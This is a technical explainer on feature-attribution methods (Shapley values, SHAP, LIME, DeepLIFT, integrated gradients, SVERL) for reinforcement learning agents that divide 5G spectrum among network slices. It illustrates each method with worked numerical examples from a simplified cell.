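# Explaining reinforcement learning agents that allocate network resources: what state-feature attribution can and cannot tell operators

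## What does an agent that allocates network resources observe, and what does it decide?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Researchers are applying it to mobile networks, where a base station must divide a fixed amount of radio spectrum among many phones, machines and vehicles that need it at once. The trained program, or agent, reads measurements such as queue lengths and signal quality and decides how to divide the spectrum, often many times a second. In published tests, such agents often beat fixed rules. But the rule an agent has learned is encoded in tens of thousands of numerical weights, and engineers cannot work it out by reading them. Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) argue in *EXPLORA* that this opacity keeps agents out of production networks, because staff cannot predict what they will do or easily troubleshoot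 them.

Feature attribution is one way to explain an agent's output. It scores each measurement by how much it contributed to that output. Most methods in use approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. To judge how useful these scores are, one first needs to know what the agent observes and what it decides.

### Blocks, slices and schedulers

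A base station allocates spectrum in physical resource blocks (PRBs), the smallest unit of spectrum and time that it assigns. According to itecspec's *5 Physical Layer*, an online copy of the 5G standard, a block spans 12 neighbouring subcarriers (narrow frequency bands), and one carrier holds up to 275 blocks. At the narrowest subcarrier spacing, 15 kHz, a block is 180 kHz wide.

A phone at the edge of the cell needs several blocks to move the data that a phone near the mast can fit into one. Delavari and Farooq (2026), in *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing*, point out that a few users at the edge can therefore take a disproportionate share of the blocks, so that queues build up even when nothing has gone wrong.

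Operators also sell different kinds of service over the same spectrum. They do this with slices, shares of the network that they reserve for one kind of traffic. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN*, list the three usual ones:

- high throughput (eMBB in the standards), for video streaming and virtual reality;
- low latency (URLLC), for autonomous vehicles and industrial automation, where packets must arrive fast and reliably;
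- massive machine-type (mMTC), for large numbers of sensors that use little power.

Allocating blocks takes two decisions, first how many each slice receives and then which users get them. The scheduler, a short algorithm inside the base station, makes the second decision. A round-robin scheduler serves users in turn, while a proportional-fair scheduler weighs each user's current channel quality against the service that user has already received. Many agents in this literature make the first decision and leave the second to a conventional scheduler, though some also choose which scheduler to use.

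An agent's observations and decisions both depend on key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities such as bitrate, delay or buffer size. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, reserve the term for summaries of service quality and call raw counters key performance measurements. In papers on individual agents, "KPI" often covers both.

### Where the agent runs

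In a traditional base station, the equipment supplier's software allocates network resources, and the operator can set targets but cannot choose the algorithm. Open RAN is an architecture that splits the base station into parts with open interfaces, so that one company's control software can read measurements from another company's radio and send commands back. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two controllers that host such software. The slower one runs applications called rApps, which use trends across many cells to set policies over a second or more. The faster one, the near-real-time controller, runs xApps, which act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. To relieve a crowded cell, for example, an rApp might write a load-balancing policy, and an xApp would then apply it when choosing which cell a particular phone should move to.

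The scheduler that assigns blocks to users in each slot stays in the base station, because a message to either outside controller and back can take longer than the time available for the decision. Researchers are still studying a proposed third kind of application, the dApp, which would run in the base station and act in under 10 milliseconds. The two controllers already host applications in operators' laboratories and on research testbeds.

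The agents discussed below are mostly xApps, which receive only the measurements their interface exposes. These measurements arrive late, as samples or averages. As Lu and colleagues note, an xApp therefore acts on a partial view of the network. In this field, "state" usually means that partial view, the list of numbers the agent receives, and each number is a state feature.

### State, action, reward and return

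Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The agent receives a state, takes an action, and then receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number that scores the immediate result. The agent's policy is its rule for turning states into actions or into probabilities of actions.

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

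Here r₀ is the reward for the present step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Delavari and Farooq set γ to 0.99 in an agent that acts every 10 milliseconds. A reward one second (100 steps) ahead therefore has about 37 percent of its full weight, and one five seconds ahead has less than 1 percent. The agent has to look ahead because its actions affect later states. In their setting, a jammer makes part of the spectrum unusable and the agent can draw on a limited reserve of blocks. If it uses the reserve early, nothing is left for the next attack, but if it uses too little, a queue forms and delays persist after the jamming has stopped.

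People set an agent's priorities through its reward, which combines the performance of several competing services into one number. Fiandrino and colleagues study two agents that control the same three slices. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the high-throughput slice's bitrate, the number of packets sent for the machine-type slice, and the low-latency slice's buffer size, which counts negatively because a full buffer means waiting. One agent gives most weight to bitrate and the other to buffer size. This difference is enough to make them divide the spectrum differently, even if the rest of the design is the same.

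The table lists these agents with two others. In *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization* (Tehrani and Alsoliman, 2025), the agent buys blocks for a company that rents network capacity, and tries to keep nearly all packets under a delay limit with as few blocks as possible.

| Work | Observes | Decides | Reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiandrino and colleagues | Bitrate, packets sent and buffer size of three slices | Blocks and scheduler for each slice | Weighted mix of the slices' KPIs |
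| Yan and colleagues | Throughput, delay, signal quality, error rate and other data for each traffic session | Each slice's fraction of the blocks | Small shortfalls in speed, delay and reliability; spare blocks |
| Tehrani and Alsoliman | Share of requests on time, delay, signal quality, demand relative to capacity, last allocation | Increase or decrease in blocks | Meeting the delay limit with few blocks |
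| Delavari and Farooq | 15 numbers, including demand, backlog, throughput, low-latency delay and usable capacity | Change in reserved blocks for each of two slices | Low delay, enough throughput, little use of the reserve |

The evidence for these agents varies in strength. Yan and colleagues ran their agent on a working 5G testbed with ten smartphones. Tehrani and Alsoliman used a large radio emulator, as did Fiandrino and colleagues. Delavari and Farooq report only simulations.

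### Two ways to build the agent

A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each available action. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Delavari and Farooq's network has 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 49 outputs, one for each permitted pair of changes to the two slices' reserves, with about 82,000 weights in total. A filter removes actions that would break a limit, such as giving back more reserved blocks than the slice has borrowed, and the agent chooses from the rest.

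To train such a network, the programmer lets it act, stores what happened, and repeatedly moves each Q-value slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. At first the agent acts at random so that it encounters many situations. In this case, the share of random actions fell from 100 to 5 percent, and training covered 2,000 simulated episodes of ten seconds each, or two million decisions. Most training happens in simulators because few operators would allow that much experimentation on their customers.

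A DQN needs a finite list of actions. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a slice's exact fraction of the spectrum, or when choices combine into a very large number of actions, designers usually turn to actor-critic methods, which use two networks. The actor is the policy. It outputs probabilities of actions or, in Yan and colleagues' agent, the mean and spread of a distribution from which the agent draws each slice's fraction. The critic estimates the expected return from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if its result exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Lu and colleagues describe as widely used in Open RAN research, also limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) gathers experience from several copies of the environment at once.

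A DQN chooses an action by comparing its estimates of each action's return. In an actor-critic agent, the actor chooses the action, while the critic helps train the actor and can be switched off once training ends. An attribution score computed on the critic may therefore describe a network that had no part in the decision.

Networks often need several agents, such as one in each of several neighbouring cells that interfere with one another. If they all learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others change their behaviour. A common remedy is to train the agents together, using a central critic that has access to the whole state and every agent's action, and then have each agent act on its own local measurements in operation. The critic's estimate for one cell can therefore depend on a queue in the next cell that the acting agent never observes.

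### A running example

Take a single cell with 50 blocks and two slices, one low-latency and one high-throughput. Every 100 milliseconds an xApp receives four state features:

- **queue length**, the amount of low-latency data waiting to go out;
- **packet delay**, how long that data has been waiting;
- **high-throughput demand**, how much the other slice's users are asking for;
- **channel quality**, how well the low-latency users can receive.

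The agent has two actions. "Hold" leaves the low-latency slice at its basic share of 10 blocks for the next period, and "raise" gives it 15. The high-throughput slice gets the remaining 40 or 35 blocks. The reward falls when low-latency packets miss a 10-millisecond target and when high-throughput users get less than they asked for.

The numbers are invented, but the design is close to real ones. *Risk-Aware Safe Hierarchical Learning for Robust eMBB-URLLC Resource Allocation in O-RAN* (2026) describes a controller whose upper-layer agent also sets the low-latency slice's share of the blocks, and the other slice gets the rest.

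Suppose the queue is long, the delay has reached 9 milliseconds, high-throughput demand is heavy and the channel is poor. A DQN might assign a Q-value of −4 to "raise" and −6 to "hold", so it chooses "raise", the action with the higher value. Both values are negative because some users will lose whichever action it takes. An actor-critic agent in the same state might instead output an 80 percent probability of raising.

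The four features are closely related. A long queue usually means a long delay, and a poor channel lengthens both. Yan and colleagues likewise say that some of their inputs can be inferred from others. These relationships will make it harder to credit each feature separately.

### What an attribution is, and what an operator would ask

An attribution gives each state feature a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output of the agent. The output has to be named, because the action, the return that follows and the agent's estimate of that return are different things. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

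Local attributions concern one decision, such as the "raise" above. Global attributions summarise many decisions, usually by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. Without absolute values, if queue length scored +0.8 in one decision and −0.8 in another, its average would be zero, although it mattered both times. Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect, however, and averaging can hide rare events. A feature that scores 5 in one emergency and zero in the other 999 decisions has a global score of 0.005, so it would rank at the bottom even though it determined the decision an operator most wants to understand.

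Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, add that explaining a reinforcement learning agent can mean more than linking one state to one action. It may also concern the agent's behaviour over many steps, or what a different action would have brought. An engineer who finds that the agent has just taken five blocks from the high-throughput slice might ask:

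1. **Which inputs drove this action?** Was it the queue, the delay, or the poor channel behind both?
2. **Would the action change if they changed?** With a delay of 5 milliseconds instead of 9, would the agent have held?
3. **Why this trade-off?** Why is a shorter wait for a few machines worth slower video for everyone else, and who set that price?
4. **Was the action good?** Did the queue clear, and would it have cleared anyway with 10 blocks?

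## How is an importance score for a state feature computed?

Attributing an action to its inputs means dividing one output among several features. Measuring each feature's effect separately is rarely enough, because the effect of one feature usually depends on the others. For example, a long queue may strongly affect the action when the channel is poor but hardly affect it when the channel is good. Shapley values, which most attribution methods approximate, account for this dependence.

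### The Shapley value

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) introduces Shapley values with the example of a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and the credit goes to the party whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. That is always the party that arrives second. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and party C has as much voting power as A or B despite holding only 2 seats.

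For an agent, the state features take the place of the parties and the output takes the place of the vote. Let n be the number of features, and let v(C) be the output when the agent knows only the features in a subset C. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in the output when the agent learns feature i on top of what it already knows. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The formula is therefore an average of the marginal contribution over every order in which someone could reveal the features. The four features of the running example have 24 orders. Queue length comes first in six of them, so its contribution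 on its own has a weight of 1/4.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms. For an agent, they are:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the difference between the output when the agent knows every feature and the output when it knows none.
- **Linearity.** If an agent follows one policy 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, each feature's score is the same 70:30 mix of its scores under the two policies.
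- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Nullity.** A feature that never changes the output, whatever else the agent knows, gets zero.

The first three axioms determine the formula, and nullity follows from them. Efficiency is the easiest to check. If the agent's probability of raising is 0.8 in this state and would be 0.3 without any feature values, the scores must add up to 0.5.

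Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also tested whether the rule matches people's intuition. In one task, three men earned money according to the highest quiz score among them. They scored 5, 4 and 0, and 52 online participants divided the resulting 5 dollars among the men. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. In this task and another, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. However, puzzles with two or three players are much simpler than a network with dozens of correlated inputs.

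The axioms determine how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but they don't specify v(C) itself. In the parliament example, v(C) for two parties can be found by counting their votes, but for a neural network someone has to decide what the output should be when, for example, only the queue length is known.

### Filling in what the agent does not know

A trained network cannot run with an input missing. Delavari and Farooq's network, for instance, needs all 15 numbers to output any Q-value. Most machine-learning models have this limitation, according to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), so every attribution method of this type needs a convention for withholding a feature.

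One could train a new agent that observes only the features in C. Beechey and colleagues reject this for explaining an existing agent, because the new agent would solve a different problem and might follow an unrelated rule. They also reject a special placeholder value, such as −1 for "unknown", because nothing in the original training gave that value its meaning. The usual solution is to leave the network alone, replace the unknown features with values from recorded states (the background data), and average the outputs. There are two ways to do it:

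- **Marginal filling-in:** v(C) = E[ f(x_C, X_rest) ]
- **Conditional filling-in:** v(C) = E[ f(X) | X_C = x_C ]

Here f is the network's output, and x_C is the set of known values in the state being explained. X is a state drawn from the background data, with values X_C for the known features and X_rest for the unknown ones, and E is the average over such draws. Marginal filling-in takes the unknown values from any recorded state, so it may combine a long queue with a delay of one millisecond. Conditional filling-in takes them only from states that match the known values, so it combines a long queue with the delays that normally accompany it.

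A small version of the running example shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy raises the low-latency share exactly when the queue is long and does not use the delay. The queue feature is 1 for a long queue and 0 for a short one, and the delay feature is 1 for a high delay and 0 for a low one. Both features are 1 in half of the recorded states and 0 in the other half. The output f is 1 for "raise" and 0 for "hold", so f equals the queue feature. Demand and channel quality play no part. In the state to be explained, queue and delay are both 1.

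The calculation needs the output for each subset of known features:

| The agent knows | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Queue only | 1 | 1 |
| Delay only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Queue and delay | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the delay is the only known feature. Marginal filling-in then draws the queue length from all recorded states. The queue is long in half of them, so the result is 0.5. Conditional filling-in draws only from states with a high delay, where the queue is always long, so the result is 1.

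There are two orders in which to reveal the features. With marginal filling-in:

- Queue first: the queue adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then the delay adds 1 − 1 = 0.
- Delay first: the delay adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, then the queue adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Average: **queue 0.5, delay 0**.

With conditional filling-in:

- Queue first: the queue adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then the delay adds 1 − 1 = 0.
- Delay first: the delay adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then the queue adds 1 − 1 = 0.
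- Average: **queue 0.25, delay 0.25**.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. They nevertheless give an engineer different answers about the same policy in the same state.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same arithmetic and conclude that conditional filling-in is a mistake because it credits a feature the function does not use. In their view, an attribution describes what happens when someone changes a program's inputs. Queue and delay may be inseparable in the cell, but an engineer can give the agent any pair of values, so breaking the correlation is legitimate.

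A drawback of marginal filling-in is that the scores depend on the policy's outputs for states that never occur. Take a second policy, which raises only when the queue is long *and* the delay is high. It acts like the first policy in every state that this cell can produce. With marginal filling-in, though, v is 0.5 for the queue alone and for the delay alone, so the scores become 0.25 each. An operator who watched the two agents on a live network could not tell them apart, yet they get different explanations. Conditional filling-in gives each feature a score of 0.25 under both policies.

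Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional version, which measures the information a feature carries about the action. The marginal version measures how the network's output depends on the value it receives for that feature. Marginal scores are more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a faulty delay reading could have caused the action. Under the first policy it could not have, and the marginal score for delay is zero.

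Most software uses marginal filling-in, mainly because sampling from a conditional distribution is difficult (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025, *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula, then assumed that features are independent so that they could compute the marginal one instead. According to *RelShap* (2026), Kernel SHAP, the best-known SHAP method, uses marginal filling-in by default. A paper on a network agent may therefore give the conditional definition but report marginal scores.

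### Kernel SHAP and LIME: methods that only query the agent

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms and find that they differ in how they remove features and how they estimate the sum. Estimation is necessary because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The running example has 16 subsets, and Delavari and Farooq's 15 inputs have 32,768. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-aided Feature Selection and Model Reduction for DRL-based V2X Resource Allocation*, study agents that choose a frequency band and a transmit power for links between vehicles. Each agent in their larger network has 80 inputs, and therefore more than 10²⁴ subsets.

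Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works on a sample of subsets. It takes three inputs: the state to explain, a set of background states, and access to the agent's output for any state. For each sampled subset, it keeps the current values of the features in the subset, fills in the others from every background state in turn, and averages the outputs. This gives an estimate of v(C). It then fits a linear model that predicts v(C) as a base value plus one score for each feature in C. The fit weights each subset by

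(n − 1) / [ (number of subsets of the same size) × |C| × (n − |C|) ]

With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. Small and large subsets get more weight because they show a feature's effect when the agent receives almost none or almost all of the other features. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which forces the scores to add up as efficiency requires. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all subsets included, the fitted scores are the Shapley values.

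Kernel SHAP runs the agent once for each combination of a sampled subset and a background state. It doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so an operator could apply it to an xApp from an outside supplier, as long as the xApp accepts test states and returns a number such as a Q-value or a probability.

LIME, an earlier method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a linear model to the agent's outputs. It generates random variations of the state, records the output for each, and gives more weight to variations closer to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original state and σ is a width the user chooses. The user also limits the number of features in the linear model to keep the explanation short. The scores are the linear model's coefficients, which describe how the output changes near the original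 state.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Kernel SHAP is a version of this regression with different weights. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values, so its scores need not add up to the output they explain. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting process also adds uncertainty. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 variations, and about 10 minutes to explain one from a large image network. The networks in allocation agents are far smaller than that image network, but an xApp may act up to 100 times a second.

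### Gradients and one-at-a-time changes

Two simpler methods don't use subsets. The first uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. The software that trains neural networks can compute the gradients for all features in a single backward pass, from the output to the inputs. This requires access to the network's weights and an output that changes smoothly, such as a Q-value or a probability. The chosen action has no useful gradient because it jumps from "hold" to "raise".

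Changing one feature at a time requires only the agent's outputs. The user replaces the queue length with a reference value, runs the agent on the modified state and records the change in the output, then restores the queue length and does the same for the delay. With n features, this takes n + 1 runs, including one on the original state. The replacements can create implausible states, a drawback that *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) attributes to any method that swaps in a single fixed value.

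Both methods can give a score of zero to features that matter when the output has levelled off. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output depends on the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and is constant beyond that. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 does not change the output. The same could happen in the cell if the agent raises whenever the queue is long *or* the delay is high. When both are true, changing only one of them leaves the action unchanged, so both features score zero, although together they fully determine the action. Shapley values avoid this because they include the orders in which each feature comes first. Measured against a state where both are low, queue and delay get 0.5 each.

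### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses the full difference between the current state and a reference state instead of the tiny change used in a gradient. It runs the network on both states and computes a multiplier for each neuron, which is the difference in the neuron's output divided by the difference in its input. For example, a common type of neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If its input is −1 for the reference state and 3 for the current state, its input differs by 4 and its output by 3, so the multiplier is 3/4.

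DeepLIFT combines multipliers in the same way as gradients. It multiplies them along each path from a feature to the output, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the feature's difference from its reference value. One backward pass gives the scores for all features, and they add up to the difference between the network's output and its reference output. The user needs the network's weights and layer structure.

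Shrikumar and colleagues note that these scores approximate Shapley values if withholding a feature means setting it to its reference value. Lundberg and Lee used this connection to develop Deep SHAP. The version Khan and colleagues describe uses many background states instead of a single reference, so the scores add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over those states.

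The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of state features. Khan and colleagues write that this is also true of Deep SHAP, but Deep SHAP uses a backward pass from DeepLIFT to avoid that growth. They also report that computation grows in proportion to the number of background states. Using their whole training record was so slow that they condensed it into 4,000 representative states with K-means, a method that groups similar data points. They then explained 1,000 test states, which still required four million comparisons between a test state and a background state.

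DeepLIFT gives up some accuracy for speed. It handles each neuron separately, and its basic rule can misplace credit when two inputs interact. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs and the reference is zero, all the credit goes to one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule for such cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They construct two networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different DeepLIFT scores. An engineer could therefore retrain an agent, get exactly the same policy, and still get a different explanation.

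### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients instead. The user picks a baseline state x′, and the method moves from there to the current state x in a straight line, changing all features together. The score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In practice, the software takes small steps along the line, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies by the total change in the feature. The line passes through the region where the output was still changing, so a flat stretch at the end does not make the score zero. The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the computed sum within 5 percent of that difference. They advise users to check the sum and take more steps if it is off. Because the method uses only the function's gradients, two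 networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed exactly. For example, an output might equal the smaller of two quantities, the data waiting in a queue and the data the channel can carry. If these are 3 and 1 and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives the channel a score of 1 and the queue a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet a set of reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers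 new proofs from different sets of axioms. A uniqueness proof therefore shows only that a method fits the chosen axioms, and different axioms lead to different scores.

The table below shows the estimated work needed to explain one Q-value in one decision by Delavari and Farooq's 15-input agent. The estimates assume 100 background states for methods that use them.

| Method | What it needs from the agent | Network runs |
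|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs for any state | About 3.3 million |
| Kernel SHAP with 2,000 subsets | Outputs for any state | About 200,000 |
| LIME with 5,000 variations | Outputs for any state | About 5,000 |
| One feature at a time | Outputs for any state | 16 |
| Deep SHAP | Weights and layer structure | About 100, forward and backward |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300, forward and backward |
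| Plain gradients | Gradients | 1, forward and backward |

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, notes that SHAP and LIME were originally tools for explaining classifiers. A classifier stays fixed after training, but an agent may keep learning, which makes its old scores out of date. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with FastSVERL, which trains a second neural network to output the scores directly. Once trained, this network produces an explanation in one forward pass, and it can keep training as the policy changes. A further network learns to predict the agent's output from partly hidden states. Its best prediction is the average output over states that share the visible values, so it also provides conditional filling-in without a separate model of how the features are related.

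### What the score is a comparison with

All of these methods except plain gradients and LIME need a reference, either a single baseline state or a set of background data, and the choice of reference can determine whether a feature appears important. For the policy that raises exactly when the queue is long, with marginal filling-in, a long queue scored 0.5 against the mixed record used above. If the background contains only quiet nights, the agent never raises in it, so v is 0 when no features are known and the queue scores 1. If the background comes from a busy hour in which the queue was always long, v is already 1 when no features are known, so the queue scores 0 even though the policy depends on nothing else.

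*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) contains a similar demonstration with a simple numerical model. With a background of zeros, each feature's score equals its value. With 100 random background points between 0 and 10, the scores are very different. This happens because, in Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, a feature with weight w scores w × (its value − its average in the background). A feature at its average therefore scores zero, however large its weight is.

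Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents a complete absence of signal, like a black image for a network that recognises objects. A radio cell has no obvious equivalent. Setting all four features of the running example to zero would describe a quiet cell, with an empty queue and no demand, but also the worst possible channel quality. If the programmer has rescaled the inputs so that zero means average, the same baseline describes average conditions instead. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. An operator who wants to know why the agent acted unusually at 6 p.m. could use states from normal evenings, and one who wants to know why it changed its decision could use the state a second earlier.

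The scores also depend on how the background data were collected. Khan and colleagues collected theirs during training, when their agents still took some actions at random, so the data include situations the finished agents might rarely produce. Beechey and colleagues instead define the average over the states the agent visits when it follows its final policy.

Importance scores also vary by chance when the background is a random sample. Wu (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, drew repeated samples from a set of hospital records and found that SHAP values and feature rankings changed from one sample to the next. Larger samples reduced the variation. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle, so a difference between sixth and ninth place is weak evidence that one feature matters more than another.

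### From single decisions to a ranking

Khan and colleagues turn local scores into a global ranking, and their first steps are typical. For each of their 1,000 test states, Deep SHAP produces a table with a row for every possible action and a column for every feature. They keep only the row for the action the agent takes, then average each feature's absolute scores over all the test states. Because several agents work in the same network, they also convert each agent's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and average these across agents.

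That conversion uses the softmax function, which makes each feature's share proportional to e raised to its mean absolute score. Softmax keeps the order of the features for each agent, but the results are not shares of influence in the ordinary sense. A feature with a score of zero still gets a positive share, and a feature with a score of 0.2 gets a share only 22 percent larger.

The choice between marginal and conditional filling-in also affects the ranking. In the queue-and-delay example, when both features are low, the local scores have the same size as before but the opposite sign. The marginal ranking therefore gives 0.5 to the queue and 0 to the delay, while the conditional ranking ties them at 0.25. An engineer who wanted to remove an input would drop the delay based on the marginal ranking, but would have no reason to drop one rather than the other based on the conditional ranking.

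Because the ranking leaves out the sign of the scores, a faulty agent that raised the allocation exactly when the queue was *short* would have the same ranking as the sensible one. Plotting each local score against the feature's value shows the direction, but the plot is more complicated than a ranking.

The average can also hide which features matter during rare events, such as a jamming attack. Ranking features separately for attack states would avoid this if the engineer knows in advance which situations to separate.

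Importance scores also hide interactions between features. Consider three policies that use only queue length and channel quality, and assume that the queue is long half the time, the channel is poor half the time, and the two are independent. The first policy raises the allocation when the queue is long *and* the channel is poor, the second when *either* is true, and the third when *exactly one* is true. The third would be a strange way to run a cell, since it withholds blocks when both problems occur. Yet under all three policies, the mean absolute Shapley value is 0.25 for each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method similarly does not explain how features interact or what logic the network follows.

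A feature can affect the output even if its global score is zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, defined on data that form a ring, in which one feature has a marginal SHAP value of zero at every data point although the output clearly depends on it. This is possible because marginal filling-in evaluates the function at points off the ring, where they could choose its values to make the contributions cancel out. To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that the test states also include unrealistic combinations of feature values. They proved that a small average score then means that removing the feature has little effect on the output, and that this holds for Kernel SHAP even when it approximates the true Shapley values badly.

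## Does the score explain the action, the predicted return or the return obtained?

An attribution can explain an agent's action, the return it obtains or its estimate of that return. A feature can strongly affect one of these without changing the others.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) noted that earlier researchers had applied SHAP to policies and value estimates without working out what the scores meant for an agent. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), provides a separate calculation for each kind of output. The extended 2025 version calls these outputs behaviour, outcome and prediction.

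### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

All three calculations use the Shapley formula and differ only in v(C), the quantity computed when the agent observes only the features in C. Let s be the state being explained, s_C the values of its features in C, and S a state drawn from those the agent visits under its own policy.

- **Behaviour:** v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ], where π(S, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state S.
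- **Outcome:** v(C) = the expected return from s if the agent uses only the features in C whenever it is in s, and all features in every other state.
- **Prediction:** v(C) = E[ V̂(S) | S_C = s_C ], where V̂(S) is an estimate of the return from state S.

The behaviour and prediction formulas apply conditional filling-in to two different outputs. Beechey and colleagues justify the behaviour formula by proving that, among all policies that use only the features in C, its average is closest to the original policy's probabilities. For a continuous action, such as a slice's fraction of the spectrum, the formula uses the policy's mean action instead of the probability.

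The outcome formula first uses the behaviour formula to get the agent's action probabilities in state s when some features are missing. It then gives the return from acting with those probabilities in s and following the full policy in all other states. Any change in the return therefore comes from the features missing in s.

When the score explains the predicted return, the calculation hides features only from the estimator. The agent still acts on all of them, so its behaviour does not change. The estimate can come from the agent's own critic or from an outside observer, and the score explains the estimate whether or not it is accurate.

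Behaviour and prediction scores require only the trained model and recorded states. Outcome scores also require running the agent with features missing, or estimating from other data what would have happened, because the recorded returns come from an agent that had all its features. Removing features on a live network would deliberately degrade the agent's decisions, so in practice outcome scores would usually come from a simulator and depend on its accuracy.

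### The road-sign example

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for reaching the destination.

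A left turn at the first junction would also have led to the destination by a route of the same length. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip.

| Output | Nothing known | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
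| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: return obtained | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the vehicle turns left or right with equal probability. At the second junction, a correct turn gives a return of 9 and a wrong turn gives −1, so the average is 4. Either feature alone is enough to identify the correct turn, which adds 5 points, and the two share the credit equally. At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but adds nothing to the return, because both routes are equally good.

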